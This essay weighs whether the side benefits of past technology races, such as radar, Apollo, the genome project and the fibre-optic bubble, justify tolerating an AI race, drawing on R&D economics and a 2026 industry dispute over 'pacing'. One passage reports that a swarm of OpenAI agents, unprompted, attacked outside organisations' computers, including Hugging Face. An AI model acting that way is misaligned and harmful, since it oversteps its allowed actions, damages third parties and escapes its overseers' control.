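# Do the side benefits of technology races justify tolerating a race in AI?

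## The argument and the people who make it

In a technology race, each side speeds up because it would gain from finishing first. Wars, the Cold War and commercial booms have all produced such races, and outsiders later used some of the results, such as radar and cheap fibre-optic capacity. Some investors, economists and policy writers see these side benefits as a reason to tolerate a race in artificial intelligence (AI).

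Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, gave a short version of the argument at Italian Tech Week in Turin on 3 October 2025. He called spending on AI "a kind of industrial bubble, as opposed to financial bubbles" and, as Paoli (2025) reported in *Jeff Bezos agrees with OpenAI's Sam Altman*, compared it to the biotechnology boom of the 1990s. Many of the companies that went public during that boom later failed or sold for a fraction of their starting value, and by 2004 the sector's accumulated losses had passed $40 billion, but the boom also led to life-saving drugs. Bezos expected AI's benefits to society to be "gigantic".

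Jeff Bezos conceded that booms waste money. In a boom "every experiment gets funded, every company gets funded", he said in Bloomberg's *Bezos Says AI Spending Boom Is a Bubble That Will Pay Off* (2025), because excited investors have trouble telling good ideas from bad ones. The investors bear the loss, and society keeps the inventions. This argument is about bubbles, which need not involve a race. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, described a motive for racing at around the same time, when he said he would rather "misspend a couple hundred billion dollars" than be late to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Where firms overspend for fear of coming second, the side benefits of the bubble are also side benefits of a race.

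### The premises

Bezos did not set the reasoning out step by step. Written as premises, it runs as follows.

1. Past technology races produced large benefits for people outside them.
2. The race caused those benefits.
3. A race in AI will do likewise.
4. The benefits exceed the harm that racing adds.
5. So governments and the public should tolerate a race in AI.

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on someone other than the one who acts. A spillover is a beneficial externality of research that reaches people who neither paid for the research nor did it. A laboratory that copies a competitor's published method receives a spillover, and so does a household whose internet access is cheap because a bankrupt company once laid too much cable. Premise 4 involves harmful externalities, since a developer in a hurry may endanger its rivals and the public as well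 as itself.

Writers on AI disagree about whether the contest is a race. Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, class it as an indefinite race, like the Anglo-German naval race before 1914. Each country's position in that race counted at every moment, and either could make up lost ground later, whereas in a definite race, such as a marathon, only the order at the finish counts. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, reply that a contest with no finish line is not a race and that a temporary lead brings little reward. Part of this disagreement is about what the word "race" means. The definition above fits if each side expects to gain by being ahead and hurries for that reason, with or without a finish line. Large spending alone does not meet it. If a government with no competitor spends heavily on a laboratory, the results are not caused by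 a race.

"Tolerate" can also mean several things: declining to stop a race, declining to slow it, or paying to speed it up. Evidence that justifies one may not justify another. Someone who opposes a halt needs to show only that the race is better than no development. Someone who opposes slowing down has to show that the race is better than the same work done more slowly, which might deliver most of the same benefits. Someone who supports a subsidy also has to show that it is better than other uses of the money. Bezos was defending a boom against the charge that it is pure loss, and he did not address whether a slower boom would have yielded the same drugs.

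### War as a source of technology

The economist Vernon Ruttan built a detailed case from military history. His lecture *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (Ruttan, 2006), on his book of the same name, covers six general-purpose technologies, which are those that many industries build on: aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and the space industries. He concluded that commercial development of each would have been "substantially delayed" without military research and purchasing.

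Ruttan paid particular attention to purchasing. A new technology starts out expensive and gets cheaper as its makers gain experience, and armed forces will buy it during the expensive years, when commercial customers hold back. Boeing's engineers began thinking about a jet airliner in the late 1940s, but doubted that early sales would cover the cost of developing one. An Air Force contract for a refuelling tanker solved that problem and led to the 707. As late as 1960, defence-related orders made up almost 80 percent of semiconductor sales, and the military's policy of "second sourcing" (keeping more than one supplier) helped new firms enter the market and spread know-how. Ruttan thought private companies could not have taken the military's place, because their managers seldom have capital they can commit for even ten years, and because the gains from a radically new technology are too diffuse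 for the firm that pays for the early work to capture. The second reason is the standard economic case for public funding wherever spillovers are large, and it also applies in peacetime.

Ruttan claimed less than his title might suggest. He called the military programmes "inordinately expensive", noted that in most cases nobody had worked out whether they were cost-effective, and held that they should be judged mainly by their military purpose. He also named molecular biology as an exception, which foundations and mostly civilian public agencies funded for more than three decades before industry moved in. He doubted that defence would play the same part again. The number of very large American defence contractors had fallen from fifteen to four between 1993 and 1996, and the armed forces had turned to shorter-term missions. He left open whether it would take "a major war, or threat of war"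 to mobilise such resources again. Ruttan therefore supports premise 1 and, to the extent that military funding is a proxy for rivalry, premise 2, but he offers little support for premise 3.

Ruttan traced the technologies to military budgets, which the economist Tyler Cowen traced in turn to fear. In *Is the lack of war hurting economic growth?* (2014), on the blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen argued that the possibility of war "focuses the attention of governments" on basic decisions such as investing in science or liberalising the economy. He was not claiming that fighting makes countries richer or repeating the Keynesian point that preparing for war puts people to work. His examples include the computer, nuclear power and the American interest in science that followed the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957. His argument is closer to premise 2 than Ruttan's because it treats the rivalry itself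 as the cause. Cowen added that growth suffers if war is too likely and property too insecure. His account implies that a moderate level of danger is best for growth, so anyone who applies it to AI has to say whether the present contest is above or below that level.

### The national mission

Other writers want to reproduce the benefits on purpose. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, accepted a programme of that scale but rejected the Manhattan Project as its model. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at the research organisation RAND, and Craig Martell was the first chief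 digital and AI officer of the US Defense Department. By their figures, the Manhattan and Apollo programmes each took about 0.4 percent of American output a year, equivalent to about $100 billion in today's economy. The Manhattan Project was secret and had a single use, while Apollo was public and civilian. They credit Apollo with "numerous technological spin-offs", the beginnings of a commercial launch industry, and scholarships, including one that paid for Martell's mother's mathematics degree.

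Chessen and Martell's AGI programme would fund AI education, safety work, a large expansion of energy supply, and research that commercial laboratories neglect. It would also help small businesses adopt AI. In this version of the argument, tolerating a race means subsidising one side of it. Yet Chessen and Martell also want careful diplomacy, so that the programme does not set off a militarised race with China. They expect wide benefits because the planners would design for them. Rivalry mainly helps persuade a legislature to pay, which matters if no other motive would raise the money. Otherwise, a mission without a rival could produce the same spin-offs, and premise 2 fails for this version.

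### The productive bubble

An earlier version of Bezos's argument appears in Carlota Perez's *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, published in 2002, after the dot-com crash. Perez divided technological revolutions into an installation phase, when speculators build more than current demand can justify, and a deployment period, when the rest of the economy puts the new capacity to use. Between the two comes a crash that ruins many of the builders but leaves what they built in place, so later users get it cheaply. The technology analyst Ben Thompson restated her theory in Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* in November 2025, using the fibre-optic cable of the late 1990s as his main example.

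In their book *Boom*, Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber argue that bubbles can leave behind inventions as well as this physical legacy. They distinguish "mean-reversion" bubbles, such as the one in American subprime mortgages, from "inflection" bubbles, in which investors bet that the future will differ greatly from the past. Inflection bubbles help investors coordinate. For example, internet providers and search engines made online shops a safer investment, the shops led to business models funded by advertising, advertising paid for free content, and the content gave internet providers a better product to sell. Without anyone directing them, each group invested because it believed the others would, and experiments that might have happened one after another over decades ran at the same time.

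In one of Thompson's examples in Stratechery, rivalry led directly to an invention. Microsoft saw the browser company Netscape as a threat and rushed to improve its own browser, Internet Explorer. In 1999 it introduced a function that let a web page fetch new data without reloading. Microsoft had raced hardest, but its invention helped others and, by letting web pages behave like office software, in time loosened the hold of its own Windows. Thompson contrasted this with virtual reality, where Meta's division had spent $83.2 billion against revenue of $10.8 billion since late 2020, without a surrounding bubble and with little to show. He wondered whether a crowd of start-ups would have done better, though that comparison may be better evidence for the value of having many firms try than for the value of haste.

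At the time Ben Thompson thought AI was plainly a bubble, with OpenAI alone committed to $1.4 trillion of deals on reported revenue of $13 billion. He hoped new power stations and chip factories would bring the kind of benefits Perez described, but hoped for less from the chips themselves, which wear out quickly. Four months later he changed his mind. In Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* (2026), he argued that AI agents, which carry out long tasks and check their own results, had pushed demand for computing power well above supply, and that businesses would pay for the agents. Derek Thompson, another writer who had used Perez to call AI a bubble, also changed his mind because of agents. Ben Thompson did not retract his view that bubbles can do good. But if the spending on AI pays for itself, there will be no crash to leave later users with cheap assets, and the benefits would have to come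 from elsewhere, such as parallel invention or the AI products themselves.

### The argument from rivals

Politicians more often defend speed in AI by arguing that a rival will get ahead if their country slows down than by pointing to by-products. Arbel and Tokson collected examples from American politics. The White House titled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". Vice President Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and the Senate Democrats' leader, Chuck Schumer, said that a country behind China on AI would fall behind everywhere. Prasad and Welch give the reasoning in more detail. They argue that transformative AI could widen the gap in economic growth year after year, and that growth decides long wars. Even a brief Chinese lead, they add, might tempt Xi Jinping to move against Taiwan before the opportunity closed. They allow one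 exception, if concerns about existential safety become overwhelming.

If every competitor signed an agreement to slow down that inspectors could verify, the argument from rivals would lose most of its force, but the spillover argument would be unaffected and would count against signing. The spillover argument would lose much of its support if nothing of value ever leaked out of AI laboratories, while the argument from rivals would get stronger because a lead would last.

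It is therefore hard to argue both that a race's benefits spread and that the leader keeps its advantage. Arbel and Tokson point out that OpenAI said little about the methods behind o1, its first "reasoning" model, when it released the model in September 2024, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. To them this shows that a lead is worth little, but it is also a large spillover. Anyone who makes both arguments has to explain how they can both hold, which is possible for some technologies. The makers of the most advanced chip-printing machines, for example, have kept their lead for decades while the whole world uses the chips.

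### The dispute over pacing in 2026

In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to make "pacing" possible, which means deliberately slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety work can catch up. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, found three claims in the letter: that the companies are close to automating AI research completely, that doing so would bring serious risks, and that an option to pace is a good response. It judged that the first claim has empirical support and that the other two rest more on qualitative argument. It also called the term "pacing" vague and proposed setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. Past a threshold, companies would have incentives to move staff and computing power into applications and safety. IFP warned that slowing AI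 could mean losing economic growth and new cures, a concern that the spillover argument also raises.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took up the call in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, without being told to, had attacked the computers of outside organisations, including the AI platform Hugging Face. He proposed outside evaluators inside every leading company, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Training would continue under his proposal, and he argued that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger.

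Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, set out the responses. OpenAI's Sam Altman accepted that pacing has downsides but said it was worth them. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction, as did Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who had reservations about who would be in control. Zuckerberg answered that liability already gives each company reason to be careful, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that market forces suffice. According to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026), President Trump objected that pacing threatened America's lead over China. None of these opponents relied on the examples of radar or Apollo. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing makes the worst outcomes more likely, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on the advice of the company then winning.

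On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. He called this a long time in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wanted a full pause in AI research and development and a negotiated international slowdown. Lifland also quoted Amodei's reasons for refusing to stop, which were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has "great benefits", and that building it safely is possible. Amodei therefore uses both the argument from rivals and the argument from benefits against stopping, while he argues for slowing down.

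Premises 1 and 2, which are historical, come first. The discussion starts with what to compare a race with, then turns to radar, the Manhattan Project, Apollo and fibre-optic networks. Premise 3, on what carries over to AI, comes next. Premise 4 is last, and it requires counting the safety lost to speed and the irreversible harms before any total can settle the conclusion.

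## What to compare the race with

Radar and cheap fibre-optic capacity were valuable, but that alone does not settle whether the races behind them were worth having. The answer depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the race. The same technology might never have come, or it might have come three years later from a calmer programme at a lower price. The net effect of racing is the difference between the two histories:

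Net effect of racing = (B_race − B_alt) − (C_race − C_alt)

B stands for benefits and C for costs, and both include effects on outsiders. The label "race" refers to the history in which the race happens, and "alt" to the best feasible alternative. A treaty that no government would sign is not feasible. A total halt is the wrong comparison if a slower programme was available.

### A worked example

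Suppose a race delivers a new technology in year 5, and the public then gains $10 billion from it every year. By year 30, the benefits total $250 billion. Together, the racers spend $40 billion. An admirer of the race subtracts this cost from the benefits and credits the race with $210 billion.

Now suppose that a single well-funded programme would have delivered the same technology in year 8 for $25 billion. By year 30 the public would have gained $220 billion. The race therefore added $30 billion of benefits and $15 billion of costs. Its net effect is $15 billion, one fourteenth of what the admirer claimed. (These invented figures ignore discounting, the practice of giving less weight to later years.)

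The result depends heavily on how much later the technology would have arrived without the race. Each year the race saves is worth $10 billion, so this race breaks even if it saves eighteen months. If haste also causes accidents with an expected cost of $20 billion, the net effect falls to minus $5 billion, even though the technology is just as useful. If nobody would have built the technology without a race, B_alt and C_alt are both zero and the admirer's $210 billion is correct, before subtracting the cost of any accidents. Much of the argument about radar or Apollo is about how long each would have taken without a race.

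### Too little research, or too much

Economists have two standard but opposing results about private research. One, which Kenneth Arrow set out in 1962, is that firms do too little research because they cannot capture all the gains, the same reason Ruttan gave. This result is the best theoretical support for the spillover argument. If firms normally spend too little, the fear of coming second could bring total spending closer to the right level.

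The shortfall seems to be large. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) compares American growth with American spending on research and development (R&D). Income per person has grown by about 1.8 percent a year, while R&D spending has been about 2.7 percent of output. If the research causes the growth, one year of it makes the country 1.8 percent richer in every later year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, that gain is worth 0.018 / 0.05, or 36 percent of a year's output. Dividing by the 2.7 percent spent gives $13.30 of benefit per dollar. The figure drops to $8.10 if the benefits take ten years to arrive, and to $4.00 if the costs include all the new equipment that workers need to use the inventions.

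Jones and Summers reach the same formula through a thought experiment about delay. A country stops all innovation for one year and then resumes exactly the same projects, so it reaches every later level of income a year late. Comparing the same projects with and without a delay is the right way to assess a race, and the experiment shows that a delay can lose a country a lot of income. But it stops innovation across the whole economy, and its result is an average over all research, whether or not anyone was racing. The result is a reason to do more research, which a government could also bring about with grants or tax credits.

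*Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) accounts for rivalry between firms when estimating the returns to R&D. A firm gains from research by others that use similar technology, because it can learn from them, but loses from research by firms that sell to the same customers, because they take its sales. To separate these effects, the economists measured how close two firms were in technology by the overlap between their patents, and how close they were in the market by the overlap between their sales. They used changes in tax credits, which make research cheaper for reasons unconnected with a firm's prospects, to help isolate cause and effect. The learning effect was much larger, and society's gross return on R&D was at least twice the private return.

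Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) extended the data to 2015 in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* and estimated that R&D returned 58 percent to society and 14 percent to the firm. They note that if firms had lost more in sales to competitors than they gained by learning from each other's research, they might have been doing too much research, in an "arms race". They also found that spillovers seemed to rise temporarily during the digital boom, between 1995 and 2004, which fits the claim that bubbles can be productive. But their method tracks what firms gain and lose from one another's research, so it would not count an accident that harmed only the public.

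Models of patent races give the opposite result. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), identical firms each choose how much to spend on a search of uncertain length, and the first to finish takes the whole prize. When more firms enter, each spends less, but the invention is still expected sooner. However, the firms spend too much on this speed, because each ignores how its own progress lowers the others' chance of winning, and because too many firms enter.

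Simple arithmetic shows why too many laboratories enter. Suppose one laboratory working alone would take four years on average. With two such laboratories working independently, the first success comes after two years on average, with three after sixteen months, and with four after a year. The fourth laboratory therefore brings the invention forward by only four months, yet it has a one-in-four chance of the entire prize. If the prize is $5 billion and taking part costs $1 billion, it will enter.

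Whether the fourth laboratory's entry is wasteful depends on the spillovers, which Loury left out. If outsiders gain $10 billion for each year that the invention comes sooner, getting it four months sooner is worth over $3 billion to them, and the fourth laboratory is worth its cost. If they gain only $1 billion a year, the four months are worth about $330 million, and most of the laboratory's spending is wasted. Laboratories are therefore more likely to do too little research when most of the value goes to outsiders and the invention would otherwise be a long way off. They are more likely to do too much when the winner's reward comes mainly from beating the others, especially if several teams are trying the same approach to something nearly within reach.

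Racing can also change what researchers produce. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, found that competition may lead to "excessively fast research with insufficient risk-taking". Risk here means the chance that a project fails, not the chance that it hurts someone. Racers may choose a quick project that will probably work over a slower one that could achieve more.

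Researchers have measured the effects of hurry in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They deposit the shapes in a public archive, which assigns each one objective measures of quality. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that the most promising proteins drew the most competition, and that teams finished them faster but less well. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depend less on publishing first, which suggests that the race was the cause. Hill and Stein estimated the cost of improving the poor structures at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. Hill pointed out in Kellogg Insight (2025) that competition can also encourage effort and early disclosure. Even so, the worked example favored the race by assuming that both routes lead to "the same technology".

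### The parts of a race

The famous races combined several things that need not go together: money, urgency, coordination, rivalry and often a guaranteed buyer. Urgency let managers run steps in parallel and settle disputes quickly. Coordination was possible because someone had the authority to divide up the work. The buyer promised to take the product before anyone knew whether it would sell. Rivalry, the fear that somebody else would arrive first, usually came with secrecy, which tends to reduce spillovers. A race deserves credit only for benefits that come from rivalry or from something that only rivalry can bring about. Programmes with little or no rivalry help to show which benefits those are.

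Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID-19 vaccines, had nearly all the other parts. It began in May 2020 as a partnership between the health and defence departments. According to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, the programme chose vaccines that provoke immunity in different ways, so that if one failed, the others could still succeed. Companies started large-scale manufacturing before their trials ended. By February 2021 regulators had authorised two vaccines. The programme put more than $30 billion into developing, making and buying doses, according to a Reuters report carried by Rappler. Pfizer declined American money for development but accepted an advance order, so the government helped that company mainly by guaranteeing to buy its vaccine.

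There was some rivalry, since the companies competed for sales and Russia named its own vaccine Sputnik V. But the American government hurried because people were dying, and it would have had the same reason to hurry if no other country had been working on a vaccine. The programme also ran several experiments at once, which Hobart and Huber count among the benefits of a bubble. Officials planned this and chose vaccine candidates that differed from one another, whereas racers may all pursue the same approach.

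CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had far less urgency and no buyer. Twelve countries founded it in 1954. They shared the cost roughly in proportion to national income and agreed on a convention that excludes military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. Tim Berners-Lee proposed the World Wide Web there in 1989 as a way for physicists to share information, and in 1993 CERN let anyone use the software for free. CERN's openness made this spillover larger.

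CERN is an imperfect counterexample, though. Its founders wanted to stop European physicists from leaving for the United States, and its scientists competed with American laboratories for discoveries. The Web also ran on the internet, which grew out of a network built for the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA. Ruttan held that no other organisation, public or private, had been willing to put the necessary resources into that network.

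The Human Genome Project, a public effort to read the whole sequence of human DNA, is more informative because it ran for eight years without a serious rival and then acquired one. It began in 1990 and aimed to finish by 2005. In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter formed a company, Celera, to do the job in three years. The leaders of the public project then moved their deadline up to 2003 and promised an early draft, less exact than the near-perfect sequence they had planned. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera stopped there, and the public project finished in April 2003. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) records that many observers credited Celera with the faster schedule.

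Celera's entry also had a downside, which Williams measured. The public laboratories had to post new sequences online within twenty-four hours. Celera restricted the use of its data, charged drug companies between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, and required a licence for any commercial product. These terms covered 1,682 of the 27,882 known genes, each for up to two years, until the public project had sequenced the same gene. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene, compared with 2.1 on other genes sequenced in the same year. Diagnostic tests used about 3 percent of the Celera genes, compared with 5.4 percent of the others. Taken at face value, these gaps amount to some 1,400 fewer papers and 40 fewer tests.

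Part of that gap arose because the public project had first targeted genes of known medical importance. Williams therefore followed the same genes before and after Celera's restrictions ended. She also compared Celera genes that became free in 2002 with those that became free in 2003, two groups that had looked equally promising beforehand. The restrictions still appeared to have cut later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent. Scientists' knowledge of the genes that stayed restricted for an extra year also remained about a year behind.

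Williams did not judge whether Celera's entry did more good than harm, but a rough comparison suggests that it did. The restrictions slowed work on 6 percent of genes. If Celera was the reason that the public project finished two years early, researchers got much of the rest of the genome sooner. This is a case of rivalry producing urgency that eight years of money and coordination had not. The restrictions were separate from the rivalry, and Williams suggests that a lump-sum payment to Celera might have worked better than the rights it used, since the genes could then have been free from the start. In the formula's terms, the best feasible alternative to this race may have been the same race without the secrecy.

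### Does the money need a war?

A defender of races can reply that legislatures need a rival to make them fund technology. The best evidence for this is Ruttan's account of how American programmes to support civilian technology kept losing their funding. The Vietnam War ended funding for a 1965 scheme that gave technical help to smaller businesses, and the well-regarded Advanced Technology Program barely survived the attacks that followed the 1994 elections. Even the successful programmes aimed at small, short-term gains.

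The budgets of the three programmes mostly support Ruttan's view. Warp Speed's $30 billion was about 0.14 percent of one year's American output, whereas Chessen and Martell put the Manhattan and Apollo programmes at about 0.4 percent a year each. The Human Genome Project cost roughly $3 billion over more than a decade. Two of the three programmes were also in medicine, and Ruttan had already named health and agriculture as the fields where civilian support lasts. Only CERN falls outside these exceptions, and its member states have funded it for about seventy years without a war.

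Warp Speed does weaken the claim in one respect. Congress was responding to a virus, which, unlike a rival, does not speed up when people work faster to beat it. A large and frightening problem can therefore get a government to spend money without starting a race.

Ruttan's own history contains a larger exception. Private companies developed electric power in its early decades without military help, and he cites estimates that electric light and power were responsible for about half of American productivity growth between 1910 and 1960. The transistor came from Bell Laboratories, which wanted something better than the vacuum tubes in telephone exchanges. The Army became important afterwards, and by 1953 it was paying for about half of Bell's transistor development and helping to build factories. War and the threat of it therefore explain the scale and speed of early development better than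 they explain the inventions.

Where Ruttan is right, the feasible "alt" is a smaller and slower programme than the race, not an equally well-funded one without an enemy. B_alt is then lower, which makes the race look better. Anyone who compares the race with a peaceful programme of the same size has to explain who would have voted to fund it.

### Three common errors

People who cite past races often count all the benefits of the resulting technology, including those that would have come later without a race. Ruttan concluded that technologies would have been delayed without military support. He noted, for instance, that the scientific and technical groundwork for jet propulsion was well under way by the late 1930s, but that the change to commercial jets would have been much slower without that support. Crediting the armed forces with every jet flight since then assumes that commercial jets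 would never have arrived without them. The benefit of military support is what passengers and airlines gained from having jets sooner, plus any lasting improvement in the aircraft.

Another error is to count only the races that succeeded, such as Apollo, and leave out failures such as the American attempt to build an aircraft powered by a nuclear reactor. The United States spent nearly fifteen years and about $1 billion on that programme. Carl Vinson, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, backed it because he believed the Soviet Union was ahead, and in 1958 the magazine *Aviation Week* wrongly reported that a Soviet nuclear bomber was already flying. President Kennedy cancelled the American programme in March 1961, before any aircraft had flown on nuclear power. The work produced some useful research on reactors cooled by molten salt, but nobody cites it as a reason to welcome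 races. Jones and Summers make the same complaint about case studies of innovation, which rarely cover failures and so may exaggerate the usual return.

People can also easily mistake the effects of spending for the effects of rivalry. In *America, Jump-started*, Gross and Sampat (2020) found that American research spending in the Second World War helped create lasting clusters of high-technology industry. Every region faced the same enemies, so if one region gained more because it received more research money, rivalry does not explain the difference. Rivalry may still explain why the government had so much money to hand out.

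## Radar and the wartime research programme

The American radar programme of the Second World War had all the features of a race, including a dangerous enemy and a guaranteed buyer. The agency that ran the programme kept a record of every research contract, and economists have used those records to trace the effects of the spending into the post-war decades. They have learned a good deal about its lasting benefits, but it is harder to tell how much the race contributed to them.

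### The Office of Scientific Research and Development

Before the war, the federal government paid for very little research outside agriculture. Foundations and companies paid for most academic science, and many academics were wary of public money because they thought they would lose their freedom if they took it. In June 1940, as France was falling, the engineer Vannevar Bush and several other senior scientists persuaded President Roosevelt to set up a committee for military research. A year later it became the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), with a budget from Congress and responsibility for medicine and engineering as well as weapons. It spent $536 million in total, or more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars.

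*The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) describes how the office hired universities and companies to do the research. A typical contract named a problem and a date for the final report, and left the method to the researchers. The office could review a proposal within a week, and contractors usually started work under a letter of intent, weeks or months before anyone signed the contract. Most contracts ran for about six months, on the understanding that the office would renew them if the work went well. The office also reimbursed overheads, which was new at the time.

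Patents caused more trouble, because the government at first reserved the right to decide who would own any invention, and several companies refused to sign. The office then let companies patent what they invented and kept a free licence for military use. The government normally kept the rights when it was paying for a whole new laboratory at a university.

Bush judged projects mainly by whether they would help win the war, and he put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because he thought rockets would come too late. Where nobody knew which method would work, the office often paid for several at once. It chose contractors for speed and quality and cared little about spreading the money around, and ten states received 90 percent of it. Military officers followed each project from the laboratory to large-scale purchase, and scientists went to the front to show people how to use the equipment.

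The office's budget does not account for the research that many scientists put aside to work on its projects. By October 1941, those projects had already involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the office's leaders, held that the time for basic research is before a crisis, so the office mostly applied what scientists already knew. Any estimate of the net effect of racing has to allow for the research these people would have done in peacetime, which is much harder to measure than the number of radar sets produced.

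### From the magnetron to the Radiation Laboratory

Radar finds ships and aircraft by sending out radio waves and detecting the reflections. American work on it began in peacetime with an accidental discovery. Invention & Technology's *The Road To Radar* describes how a researcher named Hyland was recording the strength of navigation beams near an airfield when his readings began to jump. He checked his equipment for faults before he realised that aircraft passing overhead were reflecting the beam. Admirals who were worried about torpedo planes and dive bombers recognised the value of detecting aircraft this way. By 1940 the basic science was well known, but the equipment worked poorly at the very high frequencies needed for sets that were both accurate and small enough to fit in an aircraft.

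British scientists had a solution, the cavity magnetron, a compact device that produces powerful microwaves. In autumn 1940 Sir Henry Tizard led a mission to the United States to exchange military secrets, and the magnetron was the most important thing he brought. The American microwave programme therefore started with a gift from an ally. Britain was willing to share the magnetron because it feared Germany. But if Britain and the United States had also been racing each other, Britain would have had a strong reason to keep it secret.

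The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened a laboratory to develop the device on 10 November 1940, several months before it had a final contract. It was called the Radiation Laboratory, a name meant to mislead. By January 1941 its scientists were testing radar sets on MIT roofs, and in February the Army asked for experimental sets for its planes. The staff grew from about twenty scientists to nearly 4,000 people. MIT Lincoln Laboratory lists bombing radars for aircraft, search radars for ships and radars for aiming guns among the results.

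Making radar in quantity was harder than expected. The original plan was for scientists to give manufacturers a working model to copy, but very few companies had the experience. Instead, the companies sent engineers to the laboratory to learn about each device, and the scientists kept working on it through design and production. Bell Labs, General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse supplied parts and exchanged staff with the laboratory, so the know-how had spread well beyond MIT before the war ended. By 1945 the armed forces had bought more than $3 billion worth of radar, plus $300 million of equipment for jamming enemy radar.

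In its 1946 history of the Radiation Laboratory, MIT claimed that five years of work had advanced the field by 25 years. If so, the war brought some uses of radar forward by two decades, which is a very large benefit. But MIT was judging its own work, and the estimate does not separate the effect of competing with an enemy from the effect of having 4,000 people work on one problem.

Germany offers a partial check, because it had at least as much reason to hurry. *Technological Innovation During Protracted War*, a study released by the US Defense Department, finds that Britain benefited from direction and funding from a committee under Tizard, while Germany had too many competing agencies that communicated badly. The study also attributes the American lag before the war partly to the absence of central direction, which OSRD later supplied. This comparison cannot settle the matter, because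 the three countries differed in many other ways, but all three had dangerous rivals, and rivalry did not ensure that their scientists worked together. A defender of races can fairly answer that the United States reorganised its research only when it felt threatened.

### Penicillin

The case for crediting a race with penicillin is weaker. Alexander Fleming had reported in 1929 that a mould could stop bacteria from growing, and a laboratory at Oxford under Howard Florey and Ernst Chain purified the active substance a decade later. The laboratory could not make enough for human trials, and British drug companies were too busy with war work to help. Florey went to the United States in 1941.

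OSRD's medical committee brought together a government laboratory that knew how to grow moulds and four reluctant drug companies. It passed information between them and negotiated antitrust waivers so that competitors could cooperate. Another agency, the War Production Board, later recruited twenty companies and helped them build factories. Gross and Sampat put penicillin output in 1942 at 40 million units a month, enough for forty patients at about a million units each. By June 1945 the companies were making nearly 650 billion units a month, enough for 650,000 patients. The cost of treating one patient fell from about $200 to less than $10.

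The medical committee also organised research on synthetic penicillin, which made little progress. The chance that it would succeed reportedly made companies slower to invest in growing the mould, a drawback of backing two methods at once. However, the research did contribute to useful new penicillins in the 1950s.

The army wanted penicillin because infections were killing and disabling soldiers. The war made the work urgent and provided a large customer but, as with the COVID-19 vaccines, the need for the drug did not depend on a rival's research. The programme also worked partly by suspending commercial rivalry between drug companies.

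### What the money left behind

For the final, 2023 version of *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat matched OSRD's records to American patents to find out whether the wartime research had lasting effects. They found 2,254 contracts with 461 contractors. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the pre-war share and nearly twice the Cold War peak.

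The leading example is Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of MIT and Harvard. Its patents in computing and communications, the category that includes microwave radar, rose nearly thirtyfold during the war. They then fell back to their pre-war level before rising sharply again in the 1950s, and by 1965 they were more than ten times that level. Many of the scientists who had come for the radar work stayed, and historians credit the Radiation Laboratory with helping to start the cluster of electronics companies along Route 128, the highway around Boston. Other research, including *Coordinated R&D Programs and the Creation of New Industries* by Gross and Maria Roche, also links such programmes to industries that emerged after the war.

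One county proves little, so Gross and Sampat compared clusters across the country. They defined a cluster as one field of technology in one county, such as communications in Middlesex. For each cluster they worked out the wartime share, the fraction of its patents from 1941 to 1948 that came from OSRD's research. They then estimated, for every year from 1931 to 1970:

ln(patents) = β × ln(wartime share) + cluster effect + year effect + error

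The cluster effect accounts for some places always patenting more than others, and the year effect accounts for whatever raised or lowered patenting everywhere in a given year. The term β has a different value each year and shows how closely a cluster's growth since 1930 followed its wartime share.

Until 1940, patenting grew no faster in clusters that would later receive a lot of money than in those that would receive little, which makes it less likely that OSRD had simply picked places that were already growing faster. The gap between them jumped during the war, dipped, and then rose over a long period. A cluster with twice the wartime share had 20 percent more patenting by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970. By then, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than clusters with no wartime funding.

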